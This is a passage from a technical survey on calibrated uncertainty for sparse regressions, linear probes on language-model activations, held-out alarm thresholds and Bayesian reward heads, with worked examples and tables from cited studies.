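Debiased estimates are not sparse. With uncorrelated features, the correction returns the original measurement, so each of the 4,096 coefficients in the example would get the interval y ± 1.96. Each interval has 95% coverage, but about 204 intervals for null coefficients would exclude zero. The vector of estimates would be a distance of about 64 from the truth, compared with 13.3 for the lasso. Debiased intervals are therefore better suited to a question about one feature than to a search through all of them.

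Zhang and Zhang's full method reduces the leakage by replacing X₁ with the part of it that the other features cannot predict. When the features are strongly correlated, little of X₁ remains and the interval becomes very wide.

#### Bayesian versions

Yang also shows that leaving β₁ out of the lasso penalty debiases its estimate in a single fit. This suggests a prior that shrinks every coefficient except β₁. The likelihood splits into one factor for β₁* = β₁ + Σⱼ≥₂ γⱼβⱼ and another for the remaining coefficients. With a broad normal prior on β₁* and an independent sparse prior on the remaining coefficients, β₁* stays independent of them in the posterior. Yang proves that the posterior marginal of β₁ approaches a normal distribution centred at a debiased estimate, with standard deviation 1/‖X₁‖ when the noise variance is 1. Bayesian and classical intervals therefore agree in the limit. But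 computing this posterior exactly can take up to 2ᵖ integrations.

Castillo, L'Huillier and colleagues (2024), in *A variational Bayes approach to debiased inference for low-dimensional parameters*, made it practical by using a mean-field approximation for the other coefficients only. With a flat prior on β₁*, each draw takes three steps:

1. Draw the other coefficients from the mean-field approximation, after removing the part of the data that lies along X₁.
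2. Draw β₁* from a normal distribution with mean X₁ᵀy/‖X₁‖² and variance 1/‖X₁‖².
3. Set β₁ = β₁* − Σⱼ≥₂ γⱼβⱼ.

Because the draws of the other coefficients vary, Step 3 restores much of the uncertainty that a full mean-field approximation loses when features are correlated. In their simulations, replacing those draws with a point estimate could make coverage too low.

Their hardest test, which is close in size to a small probe, uses real gene-expression measurements with 4,088 features for 71 samples. The labels are simulated using five nonzero coefficients, each equal to 4.3. Some pairs of features have correlations close to 1 or −1. The table gives averages over 100 choices of target coefficient, with 500 simulated datasets for each. All intervals have a nominal coverage of 95%.

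| Method | Coverage, real coefficient | Average length | Coverage, null coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational debiasing | 90.5% | 0.61 | 85.7% |
| Full mean-field | 26.2% | 0.46 | 97.6% |
| Debiased lasso, Zhang and Zhang | 97.1% | 4.69 | 100% |
| Debiased lasso, Javanmard and Montanari | 30.0% | 1.91 | 99.2% |
| Least squares with the true features known | 94.4% | 0.61 | 100% |

Zhang and Zhang's intervals kept their coverage by being almost eight times as long as necessary. The variational intervals were about as short as possible, but their coverage fell below 95%, and further below for null coefficients. The theory does not explain this success, since s log p is about five times √n here and the correlations are far from small. It is still the most encouraging result for probes, because someone building a probe with 80 labels works with similar dimensions.

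In *Bayesian High-dimensional Linear Regression with Sparse Projection-posterior*, Pal and Ghoshal (2024) draw coefficient vectors from an ordinary Gaussian posterior that ignores sparsity, then pass each draw through a lasso optimisation that sets most entries to zero. The draws are independent, so there is no Markov chain to check for convergence, and the same draws can be reused with a small penalty for prediction and a larger one for selecting features. However, the lasso step also shrinks the nonzero coefficients, so correct coverage of single coefficients again requires a debiased version of that step.

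### Covering the truth on average

Harris and Breheny (2025), in *A New Perspective on High Dimensional Confidence Intervals*, argue that anyone who chooses a biased estimate should accept intervals with the same bias. They replace the demand that each interval have coverage 1 − α with

(1/p) Σⱼ Cover(βⱼ) = 1 − α,

where Cover(βⱼ) is the coverage of the interval for coefficient j. The average is over the actual coefficients, not over values drawn from the prior.

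The relaxed lasso posterior starts with a lasso fit, using the λ with the lowest cross-validation error. For each feature j, it regresses both the labels and feature j on the other selected features and keeps the residuals. A least-squares fit of the label residuals on the feature residuals gives an estimate β̃ⱼ with variance σ²/ñⱼ, where ñⱼ is the squared length of feature j's residual vector. Multiplying the resulting normal likelihood by a double-exponential prior gives the two-piece distribution from the one-coefficient example, so the interval has a closed form. The method treats the selected set as fixed, so the interval leaves out uncertainty about which features belong in it.

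In simulations with 100 labels, 101 features and nominal 80% intervals, average coverage was 79.6% when the coefficients followed a double-exponential distribution. It was 69% when most coefficients were far from zero and 91% when only ten were nonzero. The table gives the sparse-case results by coefficient size and includes a variant with the minimax concave penalty, which levels off for large coefficients and so shrinks them less.

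| True coefficient, in standard errors | Lasso penalty | Minimax concave penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 98% |
| 1.5 | 49% | 61% |
| 2.9 | 36% | 49% |
| 5.9 | 33% | 69% |

With the lasso penalty, nominal 80% intervals cover the ten real coefficients only 43% of the time on average. An interpretability researcher who asks about one feature, and happens to pick a real one, will therefore more likely than not get an interval that misses its effect. The average-coverage criterion does little to prevent this. In the example with 4,096 coefficients, reporting the single point zero as the interval for every feature would give 99.8% average coverage.

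Harris and Breheny reply that the lasso estimate has the same bias, and that debiased intervals can exclude that estimate. In data on 18,975 genes from 120 rats, 981 debiased intervals did not contain the corresponding lasso estimate, compared with 71 of Harris and Breheny's intervals. Their method took 1.2 seconds, while the debiased lasso took more than six hours.

Their follow-up paper makes a stronger case. Harris and Breheny (2025), in *Alternative Likelihood Approximations for High-Dimensional Intervals for Lasso*, build two versions whose intervals always contain the lasso estimate, and measure coverage only among features that the lasso selected. With 50 labels and 100 features, nominal 80% intervals gave these results:

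| Method | Four effects of ±5: coverage | Median width | Fifty effects of ±0.5: coverage | Median width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debiased lasso | 39% | 0.44 | 51% | 0.74 |
| Full-projection version | 52% | 0.41 | 87% | 0.92 |
| Partial-projection version | 50% | 0.39 | 75% | 0.71 |
| Selective inference | 63% | 104 | 68% | 49 |

The full-projection version discards all of feature j's overlap with the selected features, while the partial-projection version discards less of the overlap with features whose estimates are small. Selective inference adjusts for the lasso's choice of features, but its intervals are too wide to use. The debiased lasso probably does badly because its guarantee applies to a feature chosen before seeing the labels. The lasso tends to select null features whose noise happened to be large, and their debiased intervals then exclude zero. Debiasing remains the better-founded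 choice for a feature named in advance, but none of these methods gave intervals that were both short and reliably calibrated for features that a lasso probe had just selected.

The table below compares the methods for graded labels with Gaussian noise. Computing times for the two priors assume 590 labels, 10,000 sampling cycles and the workstation speeds used earlier. The debiasing times are scaled up from those Castillo and colleagues measured with 71 labels, and the time in the last row is scaled down from the time for the gene data.

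| Method | Target | Guarantee | Condition on the design | Cost at p = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spike-and-slab | All coefficients | Correct coverage in the limit if every real effect is large enough | Other features cannot imitate the real ones | About 24 seconds, if the sampler moves freely between sets |
| Horseshoe | Each coefficient | Covers tiny and large effects, misses intermediate ones | Uncorrelated features of equal length | About 14 seconds |
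| Debiased lasso (Zhang and Zhang) | One coefficient chosen in advance | Correct coverage in the limit for any effect size | Weak correlations, and s log p much smaller than √n | 0.7 to 2.7 seconds each, 45 minutes to 3 hours for all |
| Variational debiasing | One or a few coefficients chosen in advance | Same as the debiased lasso | Weak correlations and few real effects | 2.1 to 3.2 seconds each, 2.4 to 3.7 hours for all |
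| Relaxed lasso posterior | Average over all coefficients | None proved; 69% to 93% in simulations at nominal 80% | None stated; correlation widens the intervals | Under a second for all |

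## Applying a sparse posterior to linear probes

All the sparse methods compared so far need the true coefficients to be sparse in the regression's coordinates. In gene-expression data, each coordinate is a gene. A language model's activations often have no such natural coordinates, and under a double-exponential prior the posterior depends on the choice of coordinates.

### Rotating the activations

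Suppose two activations x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated and scaled so that each least-squares coefficient has a standard error of 1, and the least-squares estimates are 4 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. We can describe the same texts with (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2 instead, which rotates the axes by 45 degrees and loses no information. Both least-squares estimates become 2.83, and the least-squares predictions stay the same.

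A Gaussian prior with equal variances depends only on β₁² + β₂², which doesn't change under rotation. The double-exponential prior depends on |β₁| + |β₂|, which rises from 4 to 5.66 with the rotation here. The table shows the posterior mean and standard deviation of each effect, converted back to x₁ and x₂, with λ = 1 and a variance of 2 for both priors.

| Prior | Coordinates used | Effect of x₁ | Effect of x₂ |
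|---|---|---|---|
| Double-exponential | Original | 3.00 ± 1.00 | 0 ± 0.69 |
| Double-exponential | Rotated | 2.64 ± 0.96 | 0 ± 0.96 |
| Gaussian | Either | 2.67 ± 0.82 | 0 ± 0.82 |

In the original coordinates, the sparse prior shrinks the real effect less than the Gaussian prior does and puts more posterior probability on x₂ having little effect. Both advantages disappear in the rotated coordinates. The difference between the coordinate systems grows with the number of activations. With 4,096 activations, the absolute values of a length-1 coefficient vector sum to 1 if the vector lies along one axis, but to about 51 if it points in a random direction.

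Most probes read the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to. Kantamneni and colleagues think its individual dimensions are unlikely to be special, and they use the lasso penalty only for autoencoder features. For raw activations they use a squared penalty, which corresponds to a Gaussian prior. *Clustered Self-Assessment* (2026) instead applies a lasso penalty to raw hidden states, on the grounds that many dimensions may be irrelevant to uncertainty. That would be true if uncertainty lined up with a few dimensions, but not if it lies in a random direction, because every dimension would then carry a little of it.

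### Neurons and learned features

The neurons in a layer's feed-forward block (its MLP) are a better candidate for natural coordinates because each passes through its own nonlinearity. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* compares them with the features of transcoders, which are sparse dictionaries trained to imitate what an MLP computes. On the 113 probing tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues, the neurons did as well as or better than the features of all eight transcoders tested.

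Transcoders did better at detecting specific two-word phrases. Across 1,500 phrases, probes on neurons still had a mean AUC of 0.988, where AUC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. But the text that most strongly activated the selected neuron almost never contained the phrase, while the text that most strongly activated the selected transcoder feature contained it 76% of the time. A probe can therefore predict a concept almost perfectly from a neuron that does not represent it, and a narrow interval around that neuron's coefficient would give no evidence of what the neuron represents.

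Another weakness of learned features as coordinates is that they depend on the training run. In a transcoder with 32,000 features, about 9,800 had a close match in a second run with a different random seed. With a million features, only about 22,000 did. The matching features were mostly those that closely track a single neuron. A posterior over dictionary coefficients treats the dictionary as fixed, so its intervals leave out this variation.

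### What sparse probes gained on real tasks

Kantamneni and colleagues ran the most thorough test of whether sparsity in a learned dictionary helps. They probed layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and repeated the core experiments on Llama-3.1-8B. Their baselines on raw activations were logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted trees and a small neural network. For most comparisons, they chose the method with the best validation AUC for each task twice, once with autoencoder probes among the candidates and once without, and compared the test AUC of the two choices.

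With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, validation picked an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. That is unsurprising, since a prior matters least when labels are plentiful. Kantamneni and colleagues then varied the conditions in which a good prior should help:

- With 2 to 1,024 training examples, adding autoencoder probes brought no meaningful improvement at any size.
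- With between 5% and 95% positive examples, the result was the same.
- With up to half of the training labels flipped at random, a sparse probe on 128 features did no better than ordinary logistic regression.
- On eight tasks whose test texts differed from the training texts, the sparse probes often generalised worse.

One of those eight tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". A single autoencoder feature had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 after translation into French, because it did not respond to the French phrase. Removing features that a language model judged irrelevant raised the AUC on shifted text by 0.024 for this task and 0.052 for another, far less than the shift had lowered it. The sparse probe's feature did track the concept in the English training text, so a posterior fitted to that text would have given its coefficient a narrow interval.

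Sparsity did help in one case. On a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels. All the probes had about the same accuracy overall. But on the test sentences with disputed labels, a probe using one autoencoder feature agreed with the vote more often than a 128-feature probe, which agreed considerably more often than logistic regression on raw activations. A very sparse probe has less freedom to learn systematic labelling mistakes.

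Other researchers have reported larger gains, partly because of how they combine tokens. When Kantamneni and colleagues took each feature's maximum over the whole text, autoencoder probes beat last-token baselines on 19.6% of tasks, up from 2.2%. When the baselines instead used a learned weighted average over tokens, the figure fell to 8.7%. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) warns against attributing all the disagreement to how tokens are combined, because the studies also differ in their features and classifiers.

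AUC depends only on how a probe ranks texts, so none of these results measures calibration. But they weaken the main reason to expect a sparse posterior to be better calibrated, which is that its prior describes the concept well. If the prior did describe it well, the sparse probes should have had a higher AUC than the others when labels were scarce, and they didn't.

### When sparsity is true by construction

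A concept can be sparse in the model's underlying features but not in any coordinates available to the probe. Suppose an activation vector is Wz, where z lists the strengths of a million concepts, only 100 of which are active at once, and the matrix W maps them into a few thousand dimensions. This is called superposition. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a linear formula may fail to recover a concept even when the concept is encoded linearly. Ignoring constants, recovering z in this example takes about 920 dimensions with a nonlinear method that exploits sparsity and about 20,000 with a linear one. A typical model width, 4,096, is between the two. A linear probe may therefore work on the combinations of concepts it saw in training but fail on new ones.

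*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides artificial activations whose true features are known. The activations have 768 dimensions and represent 16,384 features, about 34 of which are active at a time. Some features are correlated, and others form hierarchies, so that "golden retriever" can be active only when "dog" is. Every feature is a linear direction by construction.

Ordinary logistic probes on these activations detected the 4,096 most frequent features with a mean F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.974. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also trained autoencoders without labels and used each learned feature as a detector for the true feature it matched best. The best autoencoder design peaked at an F1 of about 0.88. The formula behind the 20,000 figure would require about 2,000 dimensions here. It overestimates what probing needs because recovering every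 concept's strength is harder than deciding whether one concept is present.

The probes had labels for about 1.6 million training activations, which favours them, so the comparison does not show how they would do with 80 labels. It does show that a concept can be sparse in z without being sparse in the probe's inputs. Each concept is a single entry of z, but its direction in the 768 raw activations is random and therefore dense, and a dense probe with a squared penalty finds it. The learned dictionary tends to mix correlated features together in one learned feature, so a single true feature can need several coefficients.

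A Gaussian prior is therefore the more defensible default for prediction from residual-stream activations. A double-exponential prior makes more sense on a dictionary, where the aim is to name a few features, but the number of coefficients a concept needs there has to be measured. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that the true dictionary gives almost perfect recovery even on new combinations of concepts, and that the features in learned dictionaries have substantially wrong directions. So better dictionaries could make the sparse prior more realistic.

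### Separable classes leave the scale to the prior

Even with the right coordinates, yes-or-no labels cause a problem that the theory for Gaussian noise does not cover. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) trains a logistic probe on 3,584 activations using 134 families of prompts. With so few examples for so many activations, some β almost always separates the two classes perfectly. Doubling that β raises the likelihood, so only the prior stops it from growing.

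A single feature is enough to show how much this matters. Suppose it equals +1 in every positive text and −1 in every negative one, for 100 texts in total. The probability that the probe assigns to the correct label is q = σ(β) for every text, so the posterior is proportional to σ(β)¹⁰⁰ exp(−λ|β|). Negative values of β have practically no posterior probability. Changing variables from β to q gives a density proportional to

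q^(99−λ) (1 − q)^(λ−1),

which is a Beta distribution with mean 1 − λ/100. With λ = 1, the posterior mean of q is 99% and its 95% credible interval runs from 96% to almost 100%. With λ = 10, the mean is 90% and the interval runs from 83% to 95%. The two intervals do not even overlap, although both priors classify all 100 texts correctly and the data are the same.

A Gaussian prior has the same problem. With thousands of features, a perfect fit is not evidence of anything, because even random labels could be separated. The scale has to come from other information. A probe builder can use held-out texts, either to choose λ by log loss or to rescale the log-odds of a probe that has already been fitted. Choosing λ by AUC would not work, because AUC depends only on the ranking, which stays the same when β is multiplied by any positive number.

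### Correlated features split an effect

Hierarchies like "dog" and "golden retriever" make features overlap, and overlap makes posterior marginals hard to read. In the extreme case, two features have identical values in every training text, and the labels fix only the sum of their coefficients, say at 1. The posterior for the first coefficient is

p(β₁) ∝ exp(−λ(|β₁| + |1 − β₁|)).

Between 0 and 1, the exponent is constant, so every way of dividing the effect has the same prior density. With λ = 1, half of the posterior probability lies in that range and a quarter lies on each side. The 95% credible interval for each coefficient is −1.15 to 2.15. Someone reading the two marginals separately might drop both features because both intervals include zero. Yet the features' combined effect is certain, and so is the prediction for any new text in which they agree.

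An interpretability researcher can avoid the mistake by looking at the joint posterior, for example by grouping highly correlated features and computing an interval for each group's total effect. This is easy with posterior draws because each draw contains all the coefficients. The interval for a prediction is trustworthy only while the features stay correlated. If a new text activates one duplicate without the other, the prediction depends on how the effect is divided between them, which the training texts did not determine. The joint posterior gives a wide interval for such a text, whereas a lasso estimate that happened to keep one of the two features does not show this uncertainty.

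### Tokens from one text are not independent

A probe trained on every token seems to have far more labels than one trained on whole texts. Eighty conversations of 500 tokens give 40,000 activation vectors, but tokens in a conversation share a topic, a speaker and usually a label. For a feature that is constant within each text, the effective number of labels is

nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of texts, m is the number of tokens in each, and ρ is the correlation between the errors of two tokens from the same text. If ρ is 0.5, the 40,000 tokens are worth about 160 independent ones. A posterior that multiplies the likelihoods of all 40,000 would have intervals about 16 times too narrow. Even with ρ = 0.1, the effective number is below 800.

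Averaging each text into one vector, or using only its last token, avoids this error but discards detail. Otherwise, related examples have to stay together when the data is split for testing. *Confidence Without Cause* trains on 134 families of prompts and tests on the one left out, repeating this for all 135, so no probe is tested on close relatives of the prompts it was trained on. Related examples also have to stay together when choosing λ, because if tokens from one conversation appear in both the training and the validation data, the validation loss favours a prior that is too weak.

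### Probes that already report uncertainty

Wang and colleagues' Gaussian process probes (2023) handle some of these problems well. They append a constant to each activation vector, normalise the result, and place an independent Gaussian prior on each linear weight. The resulting similarity between two inputs depends only on the vectors' lengths and dot product, so rotating the activations doesn't change it. The posterior has a closed form, so it needs no sampling.

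Wang and colleagues give the probability of a positive label a Beta(ε, ε) prior with ε = 0.1, which favours probabilities near 0 and 1. A positive example changes the distribution at that point to Beta(ε + s, ε). A single positive label raises the expected probability there from 50% to 98% with their choice of s = 5, or to 92% with s = 1. The user again sets the scale of the probe's confidence, but here the choice is explicit.

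The probe outputs the expected probability of a label and how certain that probability is. In one example, it gave a 57% chance that an olive is a fruit, with high certainty, which matches how people divide on the question. It gave a 91% chance that an olive on a tree is a "blicket", a made-up word, but with low certainty because there was so little evidence.

Wang and colleagues compared Gaussian process probes with ordinary linear probes, support vector machines and an ensemble of 100 linear probes, each fitted to a random resample of the labels. All their tests used images. The Gaussian process probes ranked examples about as well as linear probes, and needed as few as ten labels for some concepts. Wang and colleagues then made concepts fuzzy by flipping positive labels with a known probability. When the true probability was 50%, the ensemble gave extreme probabilities once it had eight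 or more examples, while the Gaussian process probes centred on 50% when their uncertainty was low. A likely cause of the ensemble's failure is that each member can separate a few noisy labels perfectly and become overconfident. The Gaussian process probes also detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as the best alternative, but those inputs were images of random noise, which are much easier to detect than an unusual conversation.

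These probes measure uncertainty about the probe itself, whereas Dakhmouche and colleagues measure uncertainty about a language model's answer. For each neuron, they predict the change in activation from the previous layer, using the previous layer's activations compressed to 16 directions. They fit one regression to questions the model answered correctly and another to questions it answered incorrectly, and estimate the variance of each Gaussian prior from the data. For a new question, the ratio of the two likelihoods indicates which group a neuron's behaviour resembles. A sparse logistic regression combines the 100 most informative ratios into one score.

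The table gives the AUC for telling correct from incorrect answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. All rows except the first also use the model's top answer probability. The density method fits a Gaussian to each neuron in each group and uses no regression or prior.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Ministral-8B | SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top answer probability only | 0.809 | 0.650 | 0.791 | 0.743 |
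| Sparse regression on raw activations | 0.811 | 0.829 | 0.795 | 0.769 |
| Bayesian layer regressions | 0.812 | 0.829 | 0.795 | 0.770 |
| Gaussian densities, not Bayesian | 0.812 | 0.829 | 0.796 | 0.773 |

The last three rows differ by less than the typical variation between cross-validation folds. This is expected, because the layer regressions have 16 inputs and nearly 100,000 training questions between them. With so much data, the posterior over their weights is extremely narrow and the prior hardly matters. A posterior might have been useful in the final sparse regression, which selects from many features, but Dakhmouche and colleagues use a point estimate there. For open-ended questions, they drop the layer regressions and use a plain sparse probe on the activations. Its AUC was between 0.871 and 0.896, compared with 0.791 to 0.835 for semantic entropy, which samples several answers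 and measures how much their meanings vary.

Their calibration results favour an even simpler step, isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve from scores to observed frequencies. On Llama, it reduced the expected calibration error of the top answer probability from 0.124 to 0.022, and that of the Bayesian method from 0.030 to 0.027. This made the model's own probability as well calibrated as the Bayesian score, though no better at ranking answers.

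Two recent methods also measure uncertainty about a model's output rather than about a probe's coefficients. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) trains a linear probe to predict whether a language model has graded an answer correctly. Training minimises the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which rewards calibration directly. *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (2026) uses stored activations from about 12 million tokens to estimate uncertainty in the activations of LLaMA-3.2-3B, then carries that uncertainty through to the next-word probabilities.

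### Thresholds from held-out data

A monitor often needs only a threshold above which to raise an alarm. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) set one without a posterior in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*. They monitor robots controlled by a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. Their probe is a small recurrent network that reads 6,144 activations at each step and outputs a failure score. The threshold's guarantee does not require the probe to be linear or its scores to be probabilities.

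They set aside 158 to 209 complete episodes to calibrate the alarm threshold. At most a share α of successful episodes may trigger an alarm, and at least a share β of failures must trigger one before the failure happens. The procedure, called Learn-then-Test, counts the false alarms and missed failures in the calibration episodes for each of 181 candidate thresholds. A binomial test then gives the probability of counts at least that good if the threshold violated a target. The procedure accepts a threshold only if this probability is very small for both targets, after correcting for the number of thresholds tried. With 90% confidence, every accepted threshold meets both targets on new episodes of the same kind. If no threshold passes, the procedure returns none.

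Counting false alarms by episode accounts for the dependence between steps. The simulated dataset has about 289,000 steps but only 3,180 episodes, and an episode counts as one false alarm however many of its steps exceed the threshold.

Podolinsky and colleagues repeated the procedure in 14 runs that held out different tasks, combinations of familiar elements, or entire skills. The table shows average rates in the runs where a threshold passed. The last column gives the share of those runs that stayed within the false-alarm target on unseen tasks.

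| Targets: false alarms, early detections | Runs with a threshold | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks | False-alarm target met, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 20%, at least 35% | 7 of 14 | 10%, 58% | 16%, 37% | 71% |
| At most 30%, at least 45% | 7 of 14 | 15%, 68% | 25%, 51% | 86% |
| At most 50%, at least 65% | 10 of 14 | 31%, 85% | 59%, 78% | 40% |

Every run that had a threshold met both targets on seen tasks. The guarantee does not apply to unseen tasks, and several runs use the same unseen tasks, so the shares in the last column are only rough. None of the 14 runs could meet a false-alarm target of 10%.

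Podolinsky and colleagues also tried max-conformal calibration, which sets the threshold from the highest scores of successful calibration episodes. On seen tasks, its average false-alarm rates were close to the targets or below them, but it met the target in 57% to 71% of runs. The conformal guarantee applies to the average over many calibration sets, so individual runs can exceed the target. On unseen tasks, a 20% target produced 37% false alarms.

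These guarantees require labelled data that the probe is not trained on. Suppose a developer fixes one threshold in advance and wants 90% confidence that the false alarm rate is below 1%. The calibration set needs at least 230 negative texts, with no false alarms among them. Positive examples are the tighter constraint. If the probe catches all ten held-out positives, the developer can be 90% confident only that it catches at least 79% of such cases. With three positives, the figure is 46%. Held-out calibration is therefore weakest for rare behaviours, where the posterior also depends most on its prior.

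The share of alarms that are real also depends on how common failures are. About 58% of the calibration episodes in the robot data were failures, so the first pair of targets in the table implies that at least 71% of alarms are real. For a behaviour that occurs in 1% of conversations, the same targets guarantee only that at least 2% of alarms are real.

A developer could also use posterior draws to give each text a score that accounts for uncertainty, then set the alarm threshold on held-out conversations. The error rates would then have a guarantee that holds even if the prior is bad. Held-out data can't provide the same guarantee for intervals on individual coefficients, because the true coefficients are unknown.

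## Gaussian posteriors over reward heads and how they have been tested

Reward heads usually have far more labels per coefficient than probes do, and several research groups have computed posteriors for them. Most use a Gaussian prior, which has no corner at zero and does not depend on how the activations are rotated. The formulas are short but easy to apply to the wrong quantity, because comparisons give information only about differences in reward.

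### From comparisons to a Gaussian

Write dᵢ = zᵢ⁺ − zᵢ⁻ for the feature difference in pair i, and give the head the prior θ ~ N(0, λ⁻¹I). Minus the log posterior is then

−Σᵢ log σ(θᵀdᵢ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + constant.

This function is smooth and convex, so it has a single minimum θ̂, the posterior mode. Differentiating it twice gives the Hessian, the matrix of curvatures at the mode:

H = Σᵢ wᵢ dᵢdᵢᵀ + λI, with wᵢ = σ(θ̂ᵀdᵢ)(1 − σ(θ̂ᵀdᵢ)).

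The weight wᵢ is largest, at 0.25, when the model gives each answer an even chance. The Laplace approximation to the posterior is N(θ̂, H⁻¹), so the reward of an answer with activations z has mean θ̂ᵀz and standard deviation

u(z) = √(zᵀH⁻¹z).

With 62,000 pairs and 4,096 activations, building H takes about a trillion operations, or roughly a second on the workstation assumed earlier. Gibbs sampling would take about three hours. Each new answer then takes about 17 million operations once H is built.

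### The uncertainty of a difference

Suppose a head has two features, λ = 4 and

H = diag(100, 4).

About 410 training pairs differ by 1 in the first feature, and together they add 96 to the first entry. No pair differs in the second feature, perhaps because that feature depends only on the prompt, so the second entry is only the prior's 4. The mode is θ̂ = (0.5, 0).

Suppose two new answers to one prompt have activations z⁺ = (1, 3) and z⁻ = (0, 3). Their rewards are 0.5 and 0, and their separate uncertainties are √(1/100 + 9/4) = 1.503 and √(9/4) = 1.5. But the difference in their activations is (1, 0), which has an uncertainty of √(1/100) = 0.1. The table shows how combining the separate uncertainties, instead of using the uncertainty of the difference, changes the predicted preference.

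| Calculation | Uncertainty of the difference | Preference probability, one unit of uncertainty either way |
|---|---|---|
| Add the standard deviations | 3.0 | 8% to 97% |
| Add the variances, as if independent | 2.1 | 16% to 93% |
| Apply u to z⁺ − z⁻ | 0.1 | 60% to 65% |

Only the last row is right. The unknown coefficient of the second feature raises or lowers both rewards together, so it cancels in their difference, but the first two calculations count it twice. Both of those calculations appear in published work on reward uncertainty.

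### Frequentist intervals and unreliable annotators

*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, by Liu, Lu and Sun, derives nearly the same formula without a prior. Their model lets annotators differ in reliability. An annotator with characteristics x prefers the first answer with probability σ(s(x)θᵀd), where the scale s(x) is linear in x with unknown coefficients γ. An annotator whose scale is near zero chooses almost at random, and one whose scale is negative tends to pick the worse answer. Their algorithm alternates between updating θ and γ.

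As the number of pairs n grows, √n(θ̂ − θ) approaches a normal distribution with covariance J⁻¹, where

J = I_θθ − I_θγ I_γγ⁻¹ I_γθ

and the I terms are blocks of the Fisher information matrix. The subtracted term is the information lost by having to estimate reliability as well, so it widens the intervals. A 95% interval for a reward is θ̂ᵀz ± 1.96√(zᵀJ⁻¹z/n), with J estimated from the data. If all annotators have a scale of 1, nJ is the Hessian without λI. Bayesian and frequentist intervals therefore nearly agree wherever the data outweigh the prior. They part ways on features that the comparisons never vary. The Bayesian interval falls back on the prior there, while the frequentist theorem assumes that no such feature exists.

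In simulations with three reward coefficients and two reliability coefficients, nominal 95% intervals covered the true coefficients 95% to 96% of the time. Intervals for the reward at four test points covered the true reward 92% to 94% of the time with 200 pairs and about 95% with 600. These simulations had 40 to 120 pairs per coefficient. The real application has only about 16, because it fits 2,048 activations from a 1.3-billion-parameter model to about 34,000 pairs. The theorem also assumes that the number of coefficients stays fixed as n grows. The simulated coverage is therefore weak evidence about the real intervals.

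The data come from 1,500 people in 75 countries. Reliability was higher among annotators aged 55 to 64 than in the youngest group, which was the baseline. It was also higher among those somewhat familiar with language models. The intervals, about ±0.006, are probably too narrow, because the model treats all 42,306 comparisons as independent even though each person supplied about 28 of them, always with the same age and background.

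To compare two language models, Liu, Lu and Sun add the variances of the two rewards, on the grounds that different models wrote the answers. But both rewards use the same estimated θ, so their errors are not independent even if the answers are (second row of the table above). On 805 prompts, they counted a comparison as a tie whenever the interval for the difference included zero. With ties counted as half a win, Zephyr-7B had a 50.4% win rate against Dolly-v2-7B, which is six more wins than losses. In the two examples they print, the interval extends about 1.16 on either side of the estimate, so the test may have counted many real differences as ties.

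### Four methods on the same data

*RewardUQ* compares the Gaussian posterior with three rivals:

| Method | What training changes | Source of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian linear head | One linear layer on frozen activations | The Gaussian posterior |
| Ensemble of small networks | 20 two-layer networks on frozen activations | Spread of the 20 rewards |
| Adapter ensemble | 8 sets of low-rank changes to the language model's weights, each with its own head | Spread of the 8 rewards |
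| Dropout | The language model itself, trained directly on preferences | Spread over 20 random deletions of activations |

The comparison trains reward models on three preference sets, UltraFeedback, Skywork and Tulu 3, and tests them on RewardBench, a collection of pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning. Some reward models started from Qwen3, a family of general-purpose language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Others started from Skywork versions of Qwen3 already trained on about 26 million preference pairs.

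Each answer gets an interval of its reward plus or minus c·u, and a prediction counts as confident if the intervals for the two answers do not overlap. The ranking score rewards confidence in correct predictions and penalises confidence in wrong ones:

score = C_T/(T + 0.2F) − C_F/(F + 0.2T),

where T and F are the numbers of pairs that the model ranks correctly and wrongly, and C_T and C_F are the numbers of confident predictions among them.

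The Bayesian linear head had the highest score in most settings, but the ensemble of small networks scored higher on UltraFeedback. Both methods that keep the activations frozen did much better when they started from Skywork than from plain Qwen3, where the adapter ensemble and dropout scored higher than both. This is unsurprising, since a linear head can only reweight what the activations already contain. Most earlier studies started from general-purpose models, so they probably understated how well a Bayesian head can perform.

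The ranking score measures accuracy at least as much as uncertainty, so a high score is not evidence that the intervals are useful. Suppose a model ranks 800 of 1,000 test pairs correctly, and is confident about half of the correct predictions and a fifth of the wrong ones. Its uncertainty is clearly informative, and its score is 0.37. If it reported no uncertainty, every prediction would be confident and the score would rise to 0.40.

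Calibration looked better, with an expected calibration error typically below 0.10. *RewardUQ* also introduces a bound calibration error for the intervals, which averages how far the observed frequency of a preference lies beyond the predicted bounds. This error was typically below 0.04, although it rose sharply for the ensemble of small networks on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3. But it counts only violated bounds, so a model that gave every preference a range of 0% to 100% would have an error of zero. The study also discarded settings whose calibration errors on UltraFeedback validation data exceeded fixed limits before ranking the rest, so the methods had already been partly selected for calibration before they were tested.

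Several choices make the Bayesian head's intervals hard to interpret as posterior intervals:

- The bounds on a preference probability combine the separate intervals of the two answers, as in the first row of the earlier table. In that example, the difference of 0.5 is five posterior standard deviations from zero, yet the prediction would count as unconfident.
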